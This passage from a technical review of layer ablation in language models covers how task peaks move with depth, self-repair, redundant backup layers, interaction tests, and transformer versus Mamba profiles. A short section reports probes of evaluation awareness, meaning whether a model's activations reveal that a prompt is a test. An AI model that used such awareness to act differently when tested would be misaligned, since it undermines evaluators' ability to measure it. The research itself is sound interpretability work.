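Comparing sizes raises a further problem, since a task that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. If harder problems used deeper layers, the peak could move even though both models were organised in the same way. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

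$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

For example, if only layers 10 and 20 had any effect, and layer 10's effect was three times as large as layer 20's, the score would be 12.5. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems, or with the number of facts a model had to chain together to answer a question. Each level had only 20 examples, but the result agrees with the maths study, where the same layers mattered at all five difficulty levels, so difficulty alone probably does not move a peak very far.

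### A peak that keeps its place in one family

The clearest case of a stable peak comes from activation patching. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied how models choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They compared nine variants of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they patched one sublayer's output at a time from a "clean" run into a "corrupted" one and measured how much of the original choice came back:

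$$R_l = \frac{y_l - y_{\text{corrupted}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Here $y$ is the logit difference between the two choices, and $y_l$ is its value after patching at layer $l$. A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean choice.

When attention outputs were patched, recovery peaked in a narrow band at a relative depth of 0.6 to 0.7 in all nine models. When plotted against layer index instead, the curves spread out over layers 15 to 35. Models of these sizes have between 28 and 40 layers, so the middle of the band moves from about layer 18 to about layer 25. When the residual stream was patched, recovery rose past one half at a relative depth of 0.65 to 0.70 and was nearly complete by 0.8. Patching the MLP outputs produced no sharp peak, and recovery stayed below 0.4 in every model. The stable peak therefore comes from the attention sublayers, and a sweep that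 skipped whole layers might blur it.

The attention peak did get lower in larger models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report a recovery of about 0.86 to 0.92 in the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but only 0.18 to 0.30 in those with 4 to 14 billion. They interpret this drop as the same circuit becoming more distributed as models grow.

Their own caveat weakens this conclusion considerably. The smallest models may hardly distinguish the clean prompt from the corrupted one, which makes the denominator of $R_l$ almost zero. If the clean and corrupted logit differences are 4 and −4, a meaningless change of 0.05 in $y_l$ changes recovery by 0.006. If they are 0.2 and 0.1, the same change in $y_l$ changes recovery by 0.5. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not filter out such prompts for each model, and they advise caution about the heights for the smallest variants. The large fall in height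 is between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, just where the measurements start to become trustworthy. The heights differ much less among the larger models. The position of the peak is better supported, though all nine models come from one family and share much of their training.

Even within one model, the peak's position varies with the method used to find it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers, in the most detail. They trained probes to read the model's temporal preference from its activations. They also steered the model one layer at a time, using a direction derived from a probe, and measured how much its choices shifted.

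| Method | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 19 to 22 | 0.54 to 0.63 |
| Patching attention | 24 | 0.69 |
| Probing | 26 | 0.74 |
| Patching MLPs | 31 and 35 | 0.89 and 1 |

The best probe was right 99.2% of the time. Steering worked best 4 to 7 layers before that probe's layer, where it made a long-term choice about 3.4 times as likely relative to a short-term one, and it became much less effective from layer 23 on. Steering probably works best earlier because it has to be applied before the layers that act on it. Attention at layer 24 had the largest effect of any attention sublayer, and it can't use a change made at layer 26. A probe does best once the model has finished writing the information into the residual stream.

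The best layer thus ranges from 0.54 to 0.74 even if one ignores the MLPs. That range is twice as wide as the band that contained the attention peak in all nine models. Comparing peaks between a small and a large model requires the same method on both, because a probe result from one and a steering result from the other could suggest a shift that doesn't exist.

### The one-third-depth rule

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, suggest using the layer at one third of the depth when editing facts in a model whose critical layer is unknown. For each of nine models, they took the last layer that editing methods treat as critical for storing facts and divided its index by the number of layers. The ratios ranged from 0.28 to 0.38.

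The layer choices come from EasyEdit, a software package for model editing, and are ultimately based on causal tracing. Causal tracing is a form of patching that corrupts the subject of a factual prompt and restores activations one location at a time. None of the ratios come from an ablation sweep.

They also give little reason to prefer relative depth over layer index. Five of the nine ratios are 0.28125, or 9/32, and two more are 9/28. The ratio for Llama3.2-3B, 0.34615, appears to be 9/26, although that model has 28 layers, which would make it 0.321. So layer 9 seems to be the critical layer in eight of the nine models, and their ratios differ only because the models have slightly different depths. GPT-2 XL is the one clear exception, with layer 18 of 48. Always choosing layer 9 would fit these models almost as well as the one-third rule, but the two rules would select very different layers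 in an 80-layer model. No model in the list has more than 7 billion parameters.

The rule does work for Baser and colleagues, who wanted to predict which other facts an edit would disturb by measuring how similar the model's vectors for two facts are at a given layer. In Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the correlation between similarity and disturbance at one third of the depth was within 1.5 percentage points of the best layer's correlation. A rough guess is good enough here because the correlation changes little over a wide range of layers. Finding a narrow peak would require a more precise rule.

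### Peaks that do not keep their place

The results are much less orderly for evaluation-awareness probes, which use a model's activations to predict whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that the best layer has a median relative depth of 0.46 across 35 open-weight models from seven families, and that very few models have their best layer past the midpoint.

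But a median over all sizes can hide a trend. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the best layer is late in the smaller models and early in the larger ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports two extreme cases, where the best layer was layer 3 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B and layer 2 of 64 in Qwen-2.5-32B (relative depths of about 0.05 and 0.03). In the other models, the shape of the curve varied by family more than it followed any common rule.

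It isn't clear that the same computation has moved. At layer 2 or 3, the residual stream is still close to the individual tokens, so the probe may be detecting words and formats typical of test questions. A probe that does best late in a small model may be detecting something else. In that case, the comparison across model sizes mixes two different signals, picking up whichever is easier to decode at each size. Ablating the same layers would test whether the output depends on either signal.

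A deep model can also have two peaks where a shallow one has just one. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, fed short texts such as "A church and organ" to two Llama models and trained classifiers on each layer's activations. Some classified one object by a property, such as whether it is edible. Others classified whether two objects are related, or whether an analogy between four objects is valid.

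In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the peaks came in order of complexity. Properties of single objects were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies each had two peaks, one at layers 12 to 16 and another at layers 25 to 33, with a marked dip between them.

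As a fraction of model depth, the small model's peak for relations is at 0.30 to 0.44. The large model's second peak, at 0.32 to 0.42, closely matches it, but its first, at 0.15 to 0.20, has no counterpart in the small model. Whether relative depth was preserved therefore depends on which peak one counts. If a comparison recorded only the best layer, a small change in the prompts could shift that layer from one peak to the other, and the shift would look like a large effect of scale.

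Bogdan suggests the large model may run two hierarchies of abstraction in parallel, but says it is unclear how to interpret the results. He tested one model at each size, and only the larger one had been trained to follow instructions, so size may not be the cause of the difference. He also found that neighbouring layers in the 70B model tended to alternate in what they represented, which he did not see in the small model. If ablation profiles have the same pattern, a smooth peak in a shallow model might become alternating high and low values in a deep one.

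Another of his experiments shows that a peak can move within a single model. When he put about 100 words of filler after the short text and read the activations at the last word, the information about the original objects was easiest to find in deeper layers than it was without the filler. A difference between two models can therefore count as an effect of size only if the prompts are the same length and the tokens are in the same positions.

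The peaks for maths in Llama and Qwen are more than a quarter of the model's depth apart. This is the strongest evidence against a general rule that peaks stay at the same relative depth, because it comes from ablation and involves large drops in accuracy. The evidence for stable relative depth mostly comes from models within a family. The relative depth of a peak in a small Qwen model is a reasonable first guess for a larger Qwen model, but a rather poor one for a Llama model.

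### Why peaks may shrink as models get deeper

Even a peak that stays at the same relative depth may become lower if several layers in a deep model share the work that one layer does in a shallow one. Liu and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. They consider three ways a model might use its depth. In *compositional assembly*, each layer builds more abstract information from what the previous layers computed. In *procedural assembly*, the layers are small steps along one smooth path. In *ensemble averaging*, many layers make similar contributions with different errors, and the errors partly cancel.

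Ensemble averaging makes a definite prediction about the loss. Suppose that the whole stack of $L$ layers should add an amount $g$ to the residual stream, and that each layer contributes its share of $g$ with an independent random error $\varepsilon_i$ of variance $\sigma^2$. The total is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(g + \varepsilon_i) = g + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\varepsilon_i.$$

The variance of the average error is $\sigma^2/L$. Near the best possible output, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth is proportional to $1/L$.

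Liu and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the published results of 203 training runs from the Chinchilla study of model scaling:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \text{loss}_0,$$

where $m$ is the length of the residual stream vector, $D$ is the amount of training data, and the last term is the loss that no model could avoid. The exponent for depth came out as $1.2 \pm 0.3$. When they left out the first and last layers, which behave differently from the rest, it was $1.1 \pm 0.2$. Both agree with the predicted value of 1. The fit can't settle the matter on its own, because the deeper models in these data also tend to have longer vectors, which makes it hard to separate the two terms.

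The residual stream provides more evidence. In Pythia-410m, about 99.6% of tokens received similar, fairly small updates in most of the middle layers. Most of the remaining 0.4% seemed to be the first tokens of documents. Liu and colleagues saw very little sign that simple tokens need fewer layers than complicated ones, as one would expect if the model worked by compositional assembly. Across models, the average angle of a middle layer's update shrank roughly in proportion to $1/L$.

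To decide between the other two accounts, Liu and colleagues trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a random network of 128 layers. Once training had converged, the exponent for depth approached 3 when the large network's layers were all the same, so that it followed a smooth path, but stayed close to 1 when they were independent of one another. With independent layers, neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, as they are in real language models. Liu and colleagues therefore favour ensemble averaging, but they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

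Under pure averaging, every middle layer would do the same thing, so none could be a hub. Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker version, in which layers form groups with different functions and averaging happens within each group. They illustrate this with causal tracing in Pythia-12B on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". Restoring activations brought back the answer "Seattle" in two separate regions, an earlier one at the tokens of the landmark's name and a later one at the word "downtown". Within each region, the effect fluctuated from layer to layer, and no single layer was clearly responsible.

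This version could explain how a peak stays at the same relative depth while getting lower. Suppose the layers responsible for a task always make up a tenth of the model and share the work equally. A 30-layer model has three such layers, each accounting for a third of the summed single-layer damage. An 80-layer model has eight, each accounting for an eighth. The centre of the group is at the same relative depth in both models, but the effective number of layers rises from 3 to 8. On a plot against relative depth, the two bands would have the same width, but the second would be much lower.

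*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* provides some evidence that a signal can be spread over several layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally scored 0.676 at distinguishing test prompts from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a direction associated with evaluation awareness at three layers at once lowered the score to 0.552, an effect about seven times larger than at any single layer. A random control direction had no such effect. But adding a direction is different from removing a layer, and the three-layer effect may be larger partly because the total disturbance was larger.

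### Adding a layer and removing one

If the depth term of the loss is $c/L$, the benefit of training a model with one more layer is

$$\frac{c}{L} - \frac{c}{L+1} = \frac{c}{L(L+1)} \approx \frac{c}{L^2}.$$

Going from 32 to 33 layers lowers the loss by $c/1056$, and going from 80 to 81 lowers it by $c/6480$, about a sixth as much. The same ratio may not hold for the damage from ablating one layer in 80-layer and 32-layer models, because the formula compares models that were each trained with the layers they have. Ablation instead removes a layer that the remaining layers were trained to work with.

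The simplified averaging model makes the difference explicit. Before the ablation, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2/L$. Removing layer $k$ deletes its contribution $(g + \varepsilon_k)/L$, so the remaining layers add up to too little. The expected squared error becomes

$$\frac{g^2}{L^2} + \frac{(L-1)\sigma^2}{L^2},$$

which is an increase of $(g^2 - \sigma^2)/L^2$. A model trained with $L-1$ layers would instead have an error of $\sigma^2/(L-1)$, an increase of only $\sigma^2/(L(L-1))$. With $L = 32$, $g = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, the ablation adds 0.097 to the squared error, while training with one layer fewer adds 0.001. The shallower model loses only a little averaging, whereas the ablated model also loses a share of $g$ that no other layer learned to supply.

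In this idealised case, a normalisation before the output could restore most of the missing length, and ablating the layer would then do about as little harm as training a shallower model. Real layers don't all write in the same direction, and later layers read what earlier ones wrote, so the damage can be larger or smaller than either estimate. Later layers may also compensate for the missing one, an effect known as self-repair. The difference between ablating a layer and training a shallower model is clearest at the first layer. A 31-layer model trained from scratch should be nearly as good as a 32-layer one, but skipping layer 0 of the 32-layer model ruins its output.

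The inverse depth law is therefore a reason to expect lower peaks in deeper models, but it doesn't predict their exact height. A direct test would run the same ablation on models of different depths from one family, using identical prompts and enough of them to measure small effects. It should remove single layers and also blocks of neighbouring layers that make up the same fraction of each model, such as two layers out of 32 and five out of 80, which are both a sixteenth of the depth. If single-layer damage were lower in deeper models but the damage from removing a sixteenth stayed the same, the task would still have a definite location in the deeper models, spread over more layers.

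## Redundancy and self-repair that hide where a task is computed

Removing a layer that does essential work for a task can leave performance unchanged, because another layer can do the same work in its place. Single-layer ablation then misses the computation, and the layer looks the same in the sweep as one that has nothing to do with the task.

### Two layers that can replace each other

Suppose that layers A and B of an invented model can each supply the answer to a question, and that the model needs only one of them. Let $D$ be the increase in the loss on the right answer, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Skipping A costs 0 nats because B still supplies the answer, and skipping B costs 0 for the same reason. Skipping both costs 4 nats, which divides the probability of the right answer by $e^4 \approx 55$. The interaction between the two layers is

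$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B),$$

which is $4 - 0 - 0 = 4$ here. A single-layer sweep never measures $D(A,B)$, so it can't distinguish this model from one in which A and B do nothing for the task.

The opposite happens when A and B form a chain, with A identifying the country a landmark is in and B mapping that country to its capital. The model needs both, so removing either one does the full 4 nats of damage, and removing the other as well adds nothing.

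| Arrangement | $D(A)$ | $D(B)$ | $D(A,B)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either layer can supply the answer | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Each layer supplies half | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B needs A's output | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

A model's profile would be flat at 0 if all its layers backed each other up, and flat at 4 if they all formed one chain. Neither profile has a peak to show where the task is computed, because no layer is necessary in the first case and every layer is necessary in the second. The profiles differ in height, so an experimenter who looks only at each layer's share of the damage would miss the difference.

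More measurements on the intact model may not reveal a dormant backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and effect when ablated alone. They differ only when the component that the backup replaces is missing.

A real example is GPT-2 small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. Ablating all three lowers the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

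### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in whole sublayers and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured two effects of each attention and MLP sublayer on the logit of the model's most probable token.

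They calculated the direct effect by multiplying the sublayer's output by the output matrix, with the final normalisation factor held at its value in the intact run. They measured the total effect as the change in the logit under resample ablation.

For most of the prompts and layers tested, the total effect of ablating a sublayer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the sublayer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in late layers.

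The later layers' outputs explain the discrepancy. In one example, ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 made the attention sublayer of layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. In the intact model, late MLP sublayers lowered the logit of the most probable token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call "erasure". They lowered it less when an attention sublayer that promoted this token was ablated.

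They measured the total compensation by adding up the changes in direct effect over all the later sublayers:

$$C_k = \sum_{j\,\text{after}\,k} \big(\mathrm{DE}_j^{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{DE}_j^{\text{intact}}\big),$$

where $k$ is the ablated sublayer and $\mathrm{DE}_j$ is the direct effect of a later sublayer $j$. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. An attention sublayer that adds 1.0 to the logit would then seem to be worth only 0.3 in a sweep. Compensation followed the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That figure describes how regular the repair was, not how complete. At all layers past 13, the repair fell short of the full loss on average. Attention did more of the compensating after ablations in early layers, and at layer 23 nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

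Self-repair reduces the measured effects of some layers more than others. The last layers have few or no layers after them to compensate, so their total effects stay close to their direct effects. Suppose a middle layer and the last layer each add 1.0 to the logit, and later layers restore 70% of what is lost when the middle layer is ablated. A sweep would then show a drop of 0.3 for the middle layer and 1.0 for the last. This may contribute to the pattern in ordinary sweeps where ablation does little damage in the middle layers and more in the late ones. It can't explain the early spike, since early sublayers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

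Earlier researchers had suspected that backup behaviour comes from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. They conjecture that training might occasionally break components anyway and so reward robustness, but they didn't test this. They ablated attention and MLP sublayers separately, only at the last token, in one model and on one kind of prompt. The 70% may not carry over to skipping a whole layer, which removes both sublayers at once.

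### Rescaling and noise

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looks for the same effect on ordinary text by ablating one attention head at a time in several model families. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

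Part of this repair is only the final normalisation enlarging what remains, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream. For a head with no later sublayer to react to its loss,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. For example, let the logit be 10, the head's direct effect 0.5 and $S/S'$ 1.02. The logit changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so 0.19 of the lost 0.5 comes back through a mere 2% rescaling.

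On the tokens where a head mattered most, rescaling restored around 30% of the head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and they advise treating the average as a rough indication. They also describe the average as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity, so the 30% figure is weak evidence.

The ablation method affects the rescaling. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation factor fell on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zeroing. Zeroing a last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing to it. An experimenter can avoid the rescaling by holding the normalisation factors at their values from the intact run.

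The repair also varied greatly between tokens. The same head in Pythia-410M was repaired well on some tokens and hardly at all on others, and sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. A few neurons in the last MLP often did much of the repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An experimenter therefore can't recover the true profile by multiplying every middle layer's score by the same factor.

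### Backups and standing opposition

A component that contributes more after an ablation may have taken over the ablated component's work, or it may have stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there. Rushing and Nanda give an example of the second case, in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Ablating the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ even though the model has no backup component.

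Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the usual explanation for self-repair. They asked Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal value, $\lambda = 1$, to their value for the opposite statement, $\lambda = -1$, and measured what each of 81 later directions in the residual stream contributed to the verdict. The contribution of direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

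$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the direction pushes against the neuron's signal in the intact model and pushes less as the signal weakens. A dormant backup would instead stay at its resting value until the signal had fallen far enough. The slope clearly differed from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and 52 of those 68 slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the contributions at two intermediate steps fairly well.

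This is good evidence that some apparent repair is opposition that was present before the ablation. It doesn't show that backups are rare, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions linked to words for truth and falsehood and tested one task at one token. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, which doesn't contradict the 30% for heads because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

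Even when no layer has been ablated, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the directions of the updates $u_l$ and $u_{l+1}$ in seven model families and found an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 in five of them. They suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

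Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a less selective cause. Most recent models have gated MLPs, where a gate controls how much each neuron passes on. The common gate functions are slightly negative when the gate is closed, so many neurons with closed gates subtract a little of whatever they read. In ten such models, the next MLP opposed an arbitrary direction in the residual stream by 15 to 46% of its size on average. It opposed the previous layer's update no more than it opposed the same layer's update at another token, which is hard to reconcile with selective rejection. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The similarity rose from −0.184 to 0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with normal gates.

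The same mechanism should reduce the effect of an ablation. If the next MLP normally cancels 30% of a layer's update, skipping the layer also removes that cancellation, so the stream after the next layer differs by 70% of the update instead of all of it. But gpt-oss-20b, a model from 2025, showed no such cancellation.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the layer-level Hydra experiment on a language model released in 2025 or 2026. The four models in Ahmad and colleagues' study date from 2024. The closest newer test, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), uses models that make predictions from tables of data. It reports clear self-repair after skipping middle and later layers, but none after skipping early ones.

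### Many short paths

An older account of redundancy comes from image models. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, pointed out that information can pass through a residual layer or go around it. With $n$ layers, there are therefore $2^n$ paths from input to output, compared with one in a network without skip connections. Removing one residual layer closes half of the $2^n$ paths, and removing $k$ layers leaves $2^{n-k}$.

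Veit and colleagues tested this on a network with 54 residual blocks. Deleting any one block had no noticeable effect, except that error increased slightly for the blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In VGG, a network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. As they deleted more blocks from the residual network, the error rose smoothly. Deleting ten blocks leaves $2^{44}$ paths, about a thousandth of the original number, yet the error rate was still only around 0.2.

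The path account therefore predicts little damage from removing one layer and gradual damage from removing many. But every layer lies on exactly half of the paths, so counting paths alone predicts the same damage whichever layer is removed. In language models, the damage spikes at early layers, so some paths must matter much more than others. The paths also aren't separate contributions, because each layer applies a nonlinear function to the sum of everything before it.

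Early pruning results for language models seemed to fit this picture. For example, when Gromov and colleagues pruned Llama 2 70B, its MMLU accuracy held up at first. Later work found damage in generated answers, which fits less well. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) adds that reordering the middle layers harms maths and reasoning more than tasks that mainly depend on meaning. Maths and reasoning probably rely more on chains of layers, for which the path account makes the wrong prediction.

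Basu and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2-7B give a rough idea of how much the effects of removing layers interact on general text. Removing their best set of eight layers raised the loss by 0.75 nats per token. If all eight were among the 21 layers that each raised the loss by only 0.039 to 0.087 nats when removed alone, their separate increases would add up to between 0.31 and 0.70 nats, leaving 0.05 to 0.44 nats for the interactions.

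*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) studied transformers that reverse or sort sequences. Ablating a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from ablating each one separately, though each had seemed unimportant individually.

### Testing for hidden redundancy

The most direct test is to ablate every pair of layers and compute the interaction. A model with $L$ layers has $L(L-1)/2$ pairs, which is 496 for 32 layers and 3,160 for 80. The experimenter can save the residual stream from each run with one layer missing, and then evaluate only the layers after the second ablation. The pairs add

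$$\frac{L(L-1)(L-2)}{6}$$

layer evaluations per text to the cost of the ordinary sweep. For 32 layers, that is 4,960 on top of 528, about ten times the cost of the sweep alone. For 80 layers, it is 82,160 on top of 3,240, or about 26 times the cost. Pairs also miss a computation with three interchangeable layers, and testing every possible set of 32 layers would take over four billion runs.

KL divergence can show an interaction between two layers even when they are not redundant. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with a logit difference of 4, and removing either of two layers lowers it by 1. Removing both lowers it by 2, so the effects on the logit difference add up. But the KL divergence is 0.012 for each layer alone and 0.073 for both, which gives an interaction of 0.048. It is therefore safer to look for backups with the logit difference, or at least to check that both scores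 agree.

Noise is another problem, because each interaction combines three measurements. Even if every true interaction were zero, about 23 of 496 pairs would lie more than two standard errors from zero. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The largest interactions were between late layers, but they were noisy and explained little of the gap between separate and combined effects.

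Testing blocks of neighbouring layers takes much less compute, since a 32-layer model has only 29 blocks of four layers. If removing a block does much more damage than the summed damage from removing each of its layers separately, the block probably contains layers that can replace each other. The experimenter should also run a control task, because removing four layers at once may disrupt the model more whatever the task. Testing blocks can't reveal a layer's backup at the other end of the model.

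If there is already a suspect layer, one can remove it and repeat the sweep without it. The increase in another layer's effect is

$$\big[D(A,B) - D(A)\big] - D(B) = I(A,B),$$

so this finds all of A's interactions for roughly the cost of one more sweep. Gong and colleagues used this approach on attention heads, with a different measure of damage. After they removed the three name-copying heads, the increase in effect ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. The method looks less reliable outside this well-known circuit. Its ranking agreed with independent measurements of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

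When the ablation profile is flat, comparing each layer's direct and total effects can still identify a candidate. A layer with a large direct effect but a small total effect probably has a backup or is counteracted by later layers. If the direct effect is small and the total effect is large, the layer mostly supplies something that later layers use, as the first layer in a chain does.

To find out where the repair happens, the experimenter can ablate the suspected layer and freeze one later layer at a time at its output from the intact run. If performance drops further, the change in that later layer's output was compensating for the ablation. Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backup heads together, which lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. Freezing all later layers at once leaves only the suspected layer's direct effect. But it also blocks changes in those layers that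 have nothing to do with repair, so it can make the first layer in a chain look unimportant.

Activation patching can also find layers that removal misses. In the toy case where either layer can supply the answer, patching A's intact output into a run where neither layer has the answer restores all 4 nats, although removing A had no effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effects of removing and restoring a component differ by an interaction between that component and the rest of the model. The correlation between the two methods' rankings of attention heads was 0.996 for a simple grammar task in GPT-2 small, but only 0.15 for the task with two names in GPT-2 medium. Restoration still misses a dormant backup, because the backup's output in the intact run doesn't contain the answer.

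Even a layer without a backup can look unimportant if its attention heads have opposing effects. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a model that sometimes relies on a name as a shortcut when it should use a description. Blocking attention to the name in layer 16 alone reduced use of the shortcut by 41.2 percentage points, the most for any single layer, though less than blocking it in a window of four layers. But when all the attention heads were removed from one layer at a time, layer 16 was not among the six layers whose removal reduced use of the shortcut by at least five points. Some heads in layer 16 strongly favour the shortcut and others strongly oppose it, so the effects of removing them all probably largely cancelled out.

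## Architectures and training methods that flatten the profile

A model's architecture and training can flatten its profile, as backups can. Nearly all the sweeps described so far used ordinary transformers, where skipping the first layer usually does far more damage than skipping any other. Some newer architectures move information between tokens without attention, and in some of these models that gap is much smaller.

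### Layer 0 in transformers and in Mamba

Mamba is the best-known SSM for language. Each of its layers keeps a state $h_t$ of fixed size and updates it at every token $t$. In simplified form,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t v_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the layer's input at that token, $y_t$ is its output, and $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input. An earlier token can affect a later one only through the state. The layer then adds its output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can skip it just like a transformer layer.

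Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, ran this comparison. They skipped one layer at a time in ten transformers and four Mamba models and measured the rise in loss on ten tasks. They also fine-tuned the models on each task and measured how much each layer's weights changed. The "alignment" in the table is the rank correlation between the two measurements, averaged over the tasks. It is positive if the layers whose removal raises the loss more also tend to change more during fine-tuning.

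| Model | Layers | Layer 0's share of the damage | Multiple of an equal share | Alignment | Alignment without layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 89% | 25 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 94% | 26 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 61% | 22 | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 60% | 22 | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 60% | 24 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 60% | 38 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
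| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32% | 5 | −0.74 | −0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 49% | 14 | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 54% | 17 | −0.62 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 61% | 49 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 30% | 7 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Mamba-370M | 48 | 29% | 14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Mamba-790M | 48 | 9% | 4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | 7% | 4 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The fourth column divides layer 0's share by $1/L$, the share each layer would have in a flat profile. On average, layer 0 accounts for 62% of the damage in the transformers and 19% in the Mamba models. But the two groups nearly overlap, with shares of 32% in the smallest Llama and 30% in the smallest Mamba. Only the two larger Mamba models have shares far below those of every transformer.

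If layer 0 has a share $s$, the effective number of layers is highest when the other layers share the rest equally, so

$$N_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{1}{s^2 + (1-s)^2/(L-1)}.$$

The effective number of layers is at most 2.7 out of 36 for Qwen3-8B and at most 39 out of 48 for Mamba-790M. The true numbers are lower because the remaining damage isn't spread evenly across the other layers. In Mamba-790M, layers 0, 1 and 47 were among the five most damaging to ablate on all ten tasks, and layer 46 was among them on nine. Its profile is therefore much less dominated by layer 0 than a transformer's, but it is still raised at both ends.

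The raised ends aren't specific to any task. Layer 34 also ranked in the top five on tasks such as coding and grade-school maths, and layer 29 did on reading comprehension and some common-sense questions. Someone searching for a hub would look for a layer whose rank depends on the task, as it does here. But ranks don't show how high a peak is, so these layers may barely exceed their neighbours.

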